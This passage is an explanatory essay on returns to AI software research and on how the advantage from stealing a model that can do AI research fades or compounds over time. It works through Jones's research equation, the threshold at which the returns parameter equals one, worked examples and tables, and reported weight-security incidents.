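# Returns to AI software research and the lasting value of a stolen research model

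## What does a thief gain from an AI model that can do AI research?

Returns to AI software research are the improvements in AI software that a given amount of extra research effort brings. Economists and AI forecasters study them because AI systems have begun to do some of this research, so better software could lead to more research and then to still better software. The size of the returns determines whether this loop speeds up or slows down. It also affects how much a state or company would gain, over years rather than weeks, from stealing an AI model that can do AI research.

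In discussions of this question, the leader is the developer whose model is stolen, and the thief is the state or company that takes it. The leader must have something the thief cannot yet build, but it need not be ahead of every rival.

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists largely of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, points out that when training ends, the developer has the weights in what is in effect a single computer file. Anyone who has that file can run the model on their own chips.

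Running the model takes compute, the computing power that an actor has for training models, using them and testing ideas. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed amount of compute yields, and it depends on the algorithms, data and training methods in use. If a new training method produces a model that does the same work on half the chips, software efficiency has doubled. Developers raise software efficiency through research input, which consists of the effort of human and AI researchers and the compute they use for experiments.

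### A product and a workforce

The simplest gain is a finished model that the leader has already paid to train. *Certified Safe* puts the thief's saving at hundreds of millions of dollars and treats having the weights as equivalent, for practical purposes, to having trained the model.

This gain shrinks over time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, cites estimates that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year as algorithms and chips improve. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $6 million two years later, so a thief who took only a product would hold something it could soon have made cheaply. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, concludes that the value of stolen weights need not grow if developers stop making their training runs larger. That condition has not fully held, since Anthropic, which makes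 the Claude models, was preparing to train a new base model in 2026. But the argument that a stolen model loses value as training gets cheaper does not depend on that condition.

AI research is mostly computer work: writing code, designing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. If a model can do these tasks, a thief who steals it can run many copies as researchers. The thief doesn't have to recruit or train them, and pays only for chips and electricity. Their discoveries can also remain useful after the stolen model is outdated. If the copies find a better training method, the thief can use it for every model it trains afterwards.

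The number of AI researchers a thief can run depends on its chips, while the stolen weights determine how capable each one is. Ord reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model could run "millions" of copies of it once training is over, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Stealing the weights doesn't give the thief those chips. If one copy needs eight chips, a leader with 800,000 chips to spare can run 100,000 copies, while a thief with a sixteenth as many chips can run 6,250.

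80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. These are national totals, and a government that concentrated its chips in one project could narrow the gap with any single American company. Still, a Chinese thief would probably run far fewer AI researchers than the developer it stole from.

Many recent models reach their best results by computing for longer before they answer, so each copy needs more compute and a thief can run fewer of them. Ord calculates that if a developer relies on a hundredfold increase in this kind of computing, the chips that trained the model can do only 1% as many tasks at once as they could if the same ability had come from a larger training run. Experiments reduce the number of copies further, because a thief that filled all its chips with AI researchers would have none left to test their ideas.

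A thief who copied a current model would get capable assistants but would need good researchers of its own to direct them. At the leading developers, AI systems already do part of the research, especially writing code, while people choose the questions and judge the results. Full automation, in which AI systems do all the research work that people did at an AI developer, is still a goal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the company's core business plan to be "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI.

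### What the weights leave out

In a definition reproduced in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, describe model weights as the result of several costly steps, including using a great deal of compute, collecting and processing training data, and improving the algorithms. They add that in some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

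The weights result from those steps but do not reveal them. A thief who has the weights cannot directly read from them which data the developer chose, in what order it trained on them, or which experiments failed. The thief would have to steal the training code, the data and the records of unpublished methods separately, and the experience of the staff is hard to steal at all. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also lists weights, code and data as distinct components that need protection while computers are processing them.

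The claim in *Certified Safe* that holding the weights is as good as having trained the model is close to true for anyone who only wants to use the model. It is not for anyone who wants to build the next one, because a developer that has trained a model knows how to train a better one and a thief with a copy may not. The developer can start on the next generation with its methods and staff intact. The thief has to work out comparable methods, though it can use copies of the stolen model as very good research assistants.

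Ord describes how developers can use a strong model to write new training material and remove the worst of the old. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. A thief could do the same with stolen weights and so recover some of the leader's data advantage without having seen the leader's data, though how much is uncertain.

Copying weights is also different from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on a large scale since at least late 2024. A company that distills a model must still do the training and gets only an approximation of the original, while a thief who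 copies the weights gets the model itself. But the more a company can learn from a rival's answers, the less it gains by stealing the weights.

### Has anyone stolen the weights of a leading model?

As of December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights. They wrote the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries.

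The closest case since then is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, reports that the breach affected model weights, and the Russian business outlet Инк also lists weights among the compromised data, citing the company's statement of 9 November. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" but not weights. Even if the first two accounts are right, the case is a weak precedent, because Fireworks specialises in open models, whose weights anyone may download, and none of the three accounts mentions the weights of a leading closed model. The files may have included versions that customers had adapted, which would matter to those customers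 but much less to the balance between AI developers.

American politicians and companies nevertheless act as if the danger is real. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to five AI companies asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click by stealing an advanced model. Alper, who reported on the letters for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, wrote that few cases of stolen weights are known. Khanna's request suggests that the public record may be incomplete, since a company that discovered a theft might have reasons to keep quiet and a company that failed to discover one would have nothing to report.

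According to its listing papers, which became public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training a new frontier model, meant to be among the most capable in existence, to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* puts the delay at more than a month. The disclosure is the company's own account, from a section on risks to investors, but it is some evidence of how much a leading AI company values its weights.

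### A gain in level and a gain in speed

Khanna's warning concerns the day of the theft. The theft advantage measures what the stolen model is worth to the thief as time passes after the theft. It is the thief's software efficiency divided by what it would have been at the same date without the theft. A value of 1 means the theft no longer makes any difference, and a value of 4 means the thief gets four times as much useful AI work from the same chips as it otherwise would have.

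The theft advantage is measured against where the thief would have been without the theft, so a thief can have a large advantage and still be falling further behind the leader. The initial gain therefore depends on how good the thief's own models already were. According to 80,000 Hours, the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. If those tests are a fair guide, a Chinese company that stole the best public American model would at first gain about half a year of progress. It could gain more by stealing a model that the leader had not yet released.

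Suppose that without the theft the thief's software efficiency would double every year, and that the theft quadruples it overnight. The advantage from the theft then depends on the pace of progress afterward. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Efficiency after the theft doubles every | Theft advantage on the first day | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
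| 18 months | 4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 12 months | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 months | 4 | 5.7 | 8 | 11.3 |

If the thief keeps improving at its old pace, doubling every 12 months, it has made a lasting gain in level. It stays two years ahead of where it would have been without the theft but gets no further ahead. If its progress speeds up to a doubling every eight months, it has also gained speed, and its lead grows for as long as the faster pace lasts. If its progress slows to a doubling every 18 months, the lead gradually disappears. That could happen if the theft took the thief past the easy improvements and left it with harder ones, while without the theft it would still have been making the easy ones.

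Stealing a model that is only a product can at most raise the thief's level of AI capability, but a research model could speed up the thief's progress, because its work can improve the software that runs it. Ord illustrates one way this might happen with AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. DeepMind started with a model that judged positions without searching ahead, then added a search through possible moves, which made it stronger but required much more computation. It had two copies of the strengthened model play 25,000 games against each other, then trained the original model to predict the results of the search without running it. Repeating the process produced a stronger player each time. Ord thinks a similar process may have the potential to produce explosive growth in language models' abilities.

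Go is a favourable case because every game has a winner, so it was always clear whether the program had improved. Assessing a new idea in AI research may take a costly experiment. Improvements also tend to become harder to find as the software gets better. For a thief with a fixed stock of chips, each improvement would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, but would also leave those researchers a harder problem to solve. Economists summarise the balance between these two effects in the returns parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. The thief's gain depends on whether the stolen AI researchers improve their own software fast enough to keep the advantage growing.

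## What do returns to software research measure, and why does the value one matter?

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to show that progress can either speed up or slow down when AI researchers improve their own software. The model starts with a fixed stock of chips running one AI researcher, which writes one research paper a month. Papers are the only source of progress. Researchers never write faster, but papers reduce the computing power each one needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

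Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each later doubling takes three times as many as the one before. The lone researcher writes the first two papers in two months, and the chips can then run two researchers. Those two write the next six papers in three months, and then four researchers write the next 18 in four and a half months. Because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles, every doubling takes 50% longer than the one before.

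Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The first three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, and the growing workforce finishes them in 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. In this model, efficiency therefore becomes infinite at eight months. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

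Progress slows if the number of papers needed for each doubling more than doubles each time, and it speeds up if the number rises but less than doubles. Research gets harder in both cases. If the number exactly doubles, the larger workforce just keeps up and every doubling takes two months.

The returns parameter, r, which Forethought also bases on cumulative research, expresses this in one number: how many times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. In the slowing case, suppose people had written one paper before the AI researcher started. The running total of papers is then 1, 3, 9 and 27 as efficiency doubles three times. The total has to triple for efficiency to double, so r is log 2 ÷ log 3, or about 0.63. In the accelerating case, suppose people had written four papers. The total is then 4, 6, 9 and 13.5. It has to grow only 1.5 times for efficiency to double,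 so r is log 2 ÷ log 1.5, or about 1.7.

### From Good's argument to Jones's equation

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote this passage in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and reply that the explosion may not follow, because ideas may become harder to find or the loop may run short of something else it needs, such as computing power. In the toy model's terms, Good accounted for the growing workforce but not the growing number of papers.

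In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research raises the productivity of a whole economy, in which earlier discoveries can make later ones harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used a version of it in 2020 to measure how much more research each further improvement takes in particular industries. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of self-improving AI to two other works. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out under what conditions automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate, and in 2023 Davidson published one of the first formal models of how quickly AI itself might advance.

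Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article from a research institute that measures AI progress, applies Jones's equation to AI software:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency, and its growth rate is its proportional increase per month or year. E is research input, the effort going into research at a given moment. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace.

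The difficulty exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better. If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces. If β is 0.5, each doubling reduces that growth rate to about 71% of what it was.

The crowding exponent, λ (lambda), measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.7, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

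The returns parameter, r, is λ divided by β. Suppose that software efficiency, A, grows at a steady rate. The right-hand side of the equation must then be constant, so the slowdown from harder problems must offset the speedup from more research. That happens when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of research input, E. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as research input. If research input doubles every two years and software efficiency doubles every year, r is 2. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), the paper behind Epoch AI's article, credits Bloom and colleagues with the name "returns to research effort" for this ratio.

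Forethought's definition uses cumulative research instead, and it agrees with the first definition only under certain conditions. Erdil and colleagues solve Jones's equation and find that the gain in A^β is proportional to the sum of E^λ over time. If λ is 1, that sum is all the research done so far. Once it is large compared with the starting point, doubling it doubles A^β, so A doubles 1/β times, which equals r. If λ is below 1, the definitions agree only when research input grows at a steady rate. A team of constant size that doubled its cumulative research by working for longer would get 1/β doublings, more than λ/β, because extra time does not cause crowding.

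Forethought gives a theoretical and an empirical reason to expect r to stay roughly constant while software improves many times over. The theoretical reason is that researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and each idea improves software by some proportion, so a steady rate of progress should take ever more research. The empirical reason is that costs in many industries have fallen by a similar percentage each time cumulative production doubled, a pattern that transistors and solar panels followed for decades. But those records cover production rather than research, and Forethought concedes that its evidence is mostly speculative or indirect. It also says that a mistaken assumption in the formula could overturn its whole analysis.

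### Why one is the threshold

While people do the research, if the number of researchers grows steadily, software efficiency eventually grows steadily too, whether r is below one, such as 0.5, or above it, such as 3. The value of r only sets how fast efficiency grows compared with research input.

Full automation changes this because better software then adds to the research effort that improves software. Epoch AI takes the simplest case, in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, c. If software efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of compute yields, then total research input is the two multiplied together:

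E = c × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × (c × A)^λ = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

Everything on the right-hand side is constant except A, and doubling A from any starting value multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Going from 2 to 4 therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as going from 1 to 2.

Since r is λ/β, β equals λ/r, and β − λ can be rewritten as λ(1/r − 1). This gives the rule

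length of each doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

When r is 1, the exponent is zero and each doubling takes as long as the last. When r is below 1, the exponent is positive and doublings get longer, and when r is above 1, it is negative and they get shorter. If λ is 1 and r is 0.63, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last, which matches the slowing case of the toy model.

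Forethought works through two examples in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and there is no crowding (λ = 1). If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The table adds the case where r is 1 and shows what happens if crowding is severe and λ is 0.5.

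| r | λ | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.35 | 100 days | 300 days |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.16 | 55 days | 209 days |
| 1 | any | 1 | 30 days | 152 days |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 12 days | 101 days |
| 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 4.8 days | 74 days |

Neither crowding nor the stock of chips changes the threshold of r = 1. With the first doubling fixed at a month, crowding makes progress slow less when r is below 1 and speed up less when r is above 1. A thief with fewer chips than the leader would take longer over its first doubling, but if it had the same r and λ as the leader, its later doublings would shorten or lengthen in the same proportion as the leader's.

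When r is below one, progress slows down over time, but it can still be fast. With r at 0.7, software becomes about 30 times as good in under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this to the yearly improvement in the capacity of leading AI systems in early 2025, including the gains from better chips and higher spending. Epoch AI calls the outcome below the threshold "fizzle" and the outcome above it "foom", labels it borrows from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. A developer on the "fizzle" side could still have a year of very fast progress before the slowdown became obvious.

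By contrast, when r is 3 and λ is 1, all the doublings together take about 82 days, after which efficiency would be infinite. Mathematicians call this kind of growth hyperbolic, and Davidson calls it a "software singularity" when it happens on fixed compute. Efficiency can't actually become infinite, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Forethought points out that r has to fall as software approaches that limit and would be zero on reaching it. Cunningham and colleagues let the exponents change as software improves, so in their models an acceleration that is real today can turn out to be temporary. The rule is therefore more reliable for predicting the next few doublings than for predicting where they end.

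An r of exactly 1 would be an odd coincidence, but Forethought describes how people might keep progress close to steady growth. They might put up barriers when AI seemed to be advancing too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the COVID pandemic. Progress would then be steady because of politics, even though r might be quite different from 1.

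### What counts as a doubling of software

The toy model's researchers become cheaper but not more capable. It therefore leaves out the progress real AI developers care about most, new models that can do things their predecessors could not. Forethought says developers are generally much more excited by a release like GPT-4, which was a more capable model, than by one like GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mostly a cheaper and faster GPT-3.5.

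To put efficiency and capability on one scale, Forethought counts a capability gain as one doubling if it raises the AI systems' total mental work as much as doubling efficiency would. Suppose a developer's chips can run 1,000 copies of a model. A new version that needs half as many chips per copy allows 2,000 copies, which is one doubling. Another new version needs as many chips per copy as the original, but 1,000 copies of it do as much research as 2,000 copies of the original, which is also one doubling. A version with both advantages counts as two doublings.

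It is hard to say how many copies of a weaker model equal one copy of a stronger one. Cunningham and colleagues include this exchange rate in their equations. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Older estimates imply that one extra point is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies, so a doubling takes roughly two to five points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the improvement would count as between a fifth and two fifths of a doubling, before any change in running costs. They warn that the estimates are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

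No single exchange rate between weak and strong models probably holds for all kinds of work. A thousand weak models may translate a thousand documents as well as a few strong ones, but they may never find an idea that one strong model would. The rate for research is the one that matters to a thief who wants AI researchers, and a score built from general tests may not reflect it. Erdil and colleagues add that some new methods save more compute on large problems than on small ones, and that a narrow test can become much easier to pass while a broad one hardly changes. Two careful studies of the same period could therefore measure different growth in A and report different values of r.

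Progress in training a model also differs from progress in running it. Training efficiency improves when a developer needs less compute to train a model to a given standard, and running efficiency improves when the finished model needs less compute to operate. OpenAI's measurements for image recognition, reported by Forethought, show that the compute needed for training fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and the compute needed for running fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. Efficiency doubled roughly every 15 months in both cases, but the two may not improve at the same rate in other kinds of AI.

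The equation E = c × A requires running efficiency, because AI researchers are running copies of a finished model. Most of the evidence, however, is about training. Epoch AI warns that its computer vision data measure training efficiency, and that its data on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, measure how much practice the system needs. Neither measure exactly matches the one in the equation, so an estimate of r above 1 from such data does not strictly show that AI research is above the threshold.

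Training efficiency can still add to research input indirectly. A developer that needs less compute to reach a given standard can use the compute it saves to train a larger model, whose copies do better research but usually take more compute to run. One doubling of training efficiency might therefore produce more or less than one doubling of A, as the equation uses it. A thief who copies the leader's weights immediately gets the model's capability and much of its running efficiency, but not the methods behind the leader's training efficiency.

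### The same threshold in other notations

Published work expresses the threshold in several closely related ways. Erdil and colleagues write r as λ/β, which is enough if labour is the only input to research. A 2025 paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden uses λα/β, where α (alpha) is the share of research effort that comes from labour, human or AI, rather than from compute for experiments. If α is 0.5, doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed compute raises research input by only about 41%. A λ/β of 1.5 then gives a value of 0.75, which is below one, so progress slows down.

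Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. They ask how the flow of new improvements responds to a 1% rise in software efficiency, and they add up two routes by which it can respond:

- Better software changes how hard the next improvement is to find. In Jones's equation the elasticity for this route is 1 − β.
- Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. When research input is c × A, the elasticity for this route is λ.

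Progress speeds up if the total, 1 − β + λ, is more than 1. This happens exactly when λ is more than β, which is the same condition as r above 1. Including experimental compute changes the second elasticity from λ to λα, which gives Davidson and Houlden's condition.

Cunningham and colleagues then rearrange their condition into three factors that must multiply to more than 1. The first is λ/β, which they call the return to research. The second is the response of research effort to more capable AI, and the third is the response of AI capability to software efficiency. Writing E = c × A amounts to assuming that the second and third multiply to 1. While people still do much of the research, or experiments are short of compute, the product of those two may be well below 1. If a 1% gain in software efficiency raises research effort by only 0.5%, a return of 1.5 gives a total of 0.75, so the feedback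 is too weak to speed up progress by itself.

Many published "returns" to software research are estimates of the first factor alone, and they come from periods when people did the research and the stock of compute was growing. Applying them to AI researchers also requires assuming, as Cunningham and colleagues explicitly do, that people, AI researchers and experimental compute form a single pool of research effort, each adding to software progress in the same way. Without that assumption, the results of human researchers would not show how well AI researchers would do.

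The elasticity 1 − β is also easy to mistake for r, because both have a threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that it is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress there takes ever more research. But that figure describes research in which better technology does not add to the workforce. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.75, the elasticity is 0.5 while r is 1.5. With r at 1.5, progress would speed up in Epoch AI's case of full automation on fixed compute.

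## When does the advantage from a stolen model fade, and when does it compound?

The value of r determines whether one developer's progress speeds up or slows down once AI systems do all of its research. We can see what a theft is worth over time by running the same equation twice for one thief, starting once from its own software and once from the stolen software, with the same chips in both cases.

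### One thief, with and without the theft

Under full automation on a fixed stock of chips, the equation from the previous section can be written as

growth rate of A = k × A^φ

Here φ (phi) is λ − β, and k is θ × c^λ. The value of k is the same on both paths because none of its terms depend on the theft. φ is negative when r is below one, zero when r is one, and positive when r is above one.

The comparison becomes simple with a new quantity, Q, which is A raised to the power −φ. If A grows by a small percentage, Q grows by −φ times that percentage, so the growth rate of Q is −φ × k × A^φ. Multiplying this rate by Q gives the amount by which Q changes each month:

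change in Q per month = −φ × k × A^φ × A^(−φ) = −φ × k

A has cancelled out, so Q changes by the same amount every month on both paths, however good the software is. The gap in Q that the theft opens on the first day therefore stays the same size.

If r is below one, Q rises, and a higher Q means better software. Suppose Q starts at 1 without the theft and 2.4 with it. Once Q has risen by 10 on both paths, the values are 11 and 12.4, so the difference has shrunk from 140% to 13%. The theft advantage, which is the ratio between the two levels of software efficiency, also shrinks towards one.

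If r is above one, Q falls, and a lower Q means better software. The gap between Q with the theft and Q without it stays the same while both shrink towards zero. Q without the theft therefore becomes many times Q with it, and the theft advantage grows.

If r is exactly one, Q is always 1, so we can't use it to determine whether the advantage fades or compounds. But A grows at rate k on both paths, so the advantage stays at its initial size.

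### Working through an eightfold theft

Suppose the thief's own, weaker model already does all of the thief's research, there is no crowding (λ = 1), and the theft multiplies the thief's software efficiency by 8. Without the theft, that efficiency starts at 1.

With r at 0.7, β is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, so φ is about −0.43 and Q is A^0.43. On the day of the theft, Q is 1 without the theft and 8^0.43, or 2.44, with it, a gap of 1.44. When the thief would have reached an efficiency of 8 by itself, the gap is still 1.44, with Q at 2.44 without the theft and 3.88 with it. A Q of 3.88 corresponds to an efficiency of about 24, so the advantage has fallen from 8 times to about 3 times. When the thief would have reached 64 by itself, Q is 5.94 without the theft and 7.38 with it. A Q of 7.38 corresponds to an efficiency of about 106, an advantage of about 1.7 times.

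With r at 1.2, β is 0.83 and φ is one sixth. Q starts at 1 without the theft and 0.707 with it, and this gap of 0.293 stays constant. When the thief would have reached an efficiency of 8 on its own, Q is 0.707 without the theft and 0.414 with it. The stolen software has reached an efficiency of 198, so the advantage is a factor of 25. When the thief would have reached 64, Q is 0.5 without the theft and 0.207 with it, and the advantage is a factor of 198.

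| r | λ | Theft advantage on the first day | When the thief would have reached 8 by itself | When it would have reached 64 by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | any | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 8 | 25 | 198 |

Crowding makes φ smaller, so the advantage moves away from 8 more slowly in both directions.

The growth rate depends only on A, so a thief that jumps from 1 to 8 then follows the path it would have followed anyway, but earlier. If its first doubling without the theft would have taken a month, the theft saves it 4.2 months when r is 0.7 and 2.7 months when r is 1.2. The theft advantage at any date is the factor by which the thief's software would have improved over the following 4.2 or 2.7 months without the theft. Because the head start stays fixed, the advantage shrinks as progress slows and grows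 as progress speeds up.

This reasoning doesn't depend on the exact form of the equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of software whose growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A. Its progress keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite at a particular date, and a theft advantage would still compound. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for 1 + λ − β. His r has the same threshold of one but a different value: with λ at 1 and the returns parameter at 0.7, it is 0.57.)

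Other work reaches the same conclusion about other kinds of lead. Ord warns that AI systems improving AI would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that if economic growth keeps accelerating after human-level AI arrives, an initial economic lead keeps getting bigger.

### If the thief would otherwise have only human researchers

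In the example, the thief had AI researchers on both paths. A thief without them also gains a one-time jump in research labour, because the theft changes its research input from the number of people it employs to c × A, the work of the stolen model's copies.

The theft immediately gives the thief more researchers but also harder research problems. With r at 0.7 and λ at 1, multiplying software efficiency by 8 cuts the growth from each unit of research input to about a twentieth of what it was. Unless the stolen model supplies about 20 times as much research input as the thief's staff did, the thief's software will improve more slowly than before the theft, though from a much higher level.

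The size of the initial speed-up is uncertain. Forethought expects full automation to bring the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and guesses that the time software takes to double would fall from about six months to a month or two. But it allows that the first systems able to do all the work might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) treats the initial speed-up as a parameter separate from r.

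Suppose the thief's staff stays the same size and would have doubled its software efficiency in the first year without the stolen model, and the model does 30 times as much research as that staff. With r at 0.7 and λ at 1, the equation gives the following results.

| Years after the theft | Software efficiency without the theft | With the theft | Theft advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
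| 1 | 2 | 31 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 72 | 26 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 134 | 38 |

The advantage grows even though r is below one, because better software adds to the research workforce only on the path with the theft. On the other path, people do the research, and their number doesn't grow as software improves. If the thief would have automated its research with its own model at the end of the third year without the theft, the two paths would follow the same equation from then on, and the advantage would fall from 38 to about 11 after one year and about 6 after two.

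If r is below one, the advantage fades only after the date when the thief would have automated its research anyway. Until then the advantage can grow, and how long the thief would have taken to build its own AI researchers may matter more than the exact value of r.

### How long a fading advantage lasts

An advantage that fades can still be large. In Forethought's example with r at 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Suppose a theft improved a thief's software eightfold, and the thief then achieved the same gain as in the example. After 300 days, its software would have improved 256-fold in total. Without the theft, its human researchers would have kept doubling its software every six months, for about a threefold improvement, so the advantage would be about 80-fold. The example assumes that the first doubling takes one month, which a thief with few chips might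 not manage.

If the thief's own model already did all of the thief's research, the advantage would be smaller. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling that would take one month without the theft, the advantage would be a factor of about 1.8 after a year. That would still be like having 80% more chips to run AI systems on, a large gain for a state that can't buy as many as it wants.

A thief short of chips also keeps its advantage for longer, because it would have been slow to make the same progress by itself. If λ is 1, a thief with a sixteenth as many chips takes 16 times as long for each doubling. Without the theft, it would have needed five and a half years to improve its software eightfold, so its advantage would still be 3 that long after the theft. A state that wants AI for a particular purpose, such as breaking into computer networks, might get most of the value it wanted within the first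 few months.

### Progress that comes in steps

The equation assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, a developer often has to train a new model before its AI researchers improve. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that efficiency cannot become infinite at a particular date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Progress can keep accelerating if the generation time stays fixed, but each new model can only build on the one before it.

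A compounding advantage grows much more slowly when the thief's software improves in steps rather than smoothly. For the eightfold theft, with r at 1.2, λ at 1 and a first doubling of one month, smooth progress increases the advantage from 8 to 31 after three months and to more than 80,000 after six. If the thief instead finishes a new model only once every three months, and its researchers work at the pace of the last model until then, the advantage is 10 after three months and 14 after six. It still grows because, when r is above one, better software gains proportionally more at every step.

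Forethought thinks developers could shorten the steps. If better methods made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish training three times as fast and still use ten times as much effective compute. Improvements that need no new training run, such as better tools around an existing model, would also help. Ord accepts that such gains might work for a while but thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. If he is right, the smooth equation's very large numbers for r above one are unreliable, but the direction of change it predicts is still reliable.

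### If r falls as software improves

The advantage compounds only while r stays above one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI development as a series of cycles, finds that growing difficulty can end a period of self-reinforcing progress.

In the example with r at 1.2, suppose software cannot become more than 1,000 times as efficient as the thief's was at the start. When the stolen software reaches that ceiling, the thief would have reached only about 20 times the starting efficiency without the theft, so the advantage peaks at 51. The stolen software then stops improving, and the advantage is gone 2.7 months later, when the thief would have reached the ceiling anyway. A real limit would probably slow progress gradually, but the advantage would still grow at first and then fade.

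The distance to the limit therefore matters. Forethought sees no reason for the limit to be just above human ability, since humans are probably only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. It also expects that training the first AI systems that can do all AI research will take far more computation than a human brain uses in growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. Both arguments suggest that the limit is distant, but they do not show how quickly r would fall on the way there.

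### If the thief could have learned the ideas anyway

The two-path comparison also assumes that the thief gets no ideas from outside, but companies publish some of their methods, and the thief can study rivals' products. Most of these ideas help the thief more on the path without the theft, since the stolen model already benefits from many of them.

Suppose that a month after the theft the leader publishes everything that made the stolen model better, and that without the theft the thief could have used it immediately to reach an efficiency of 8. With r at 1.2, publication would cut the theft advantage from about 11 to 2.7. With r at 0.7, it would cut it from about 5.4 to 1.4. When r is above one, the remaining advantage compounds again from its lower level, because the thief used the extra month to make its own improvements.

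*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that if organisations share improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-reinforcing even when no single organisation could achieve this. Progress could then speed up everywhere without making a theft more valuable, because the thief would have received many of the shared improvements anyway. The less leading companies publish, the closer the thief's situation comes to the two-path comparison.

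### If AI does only part of the research

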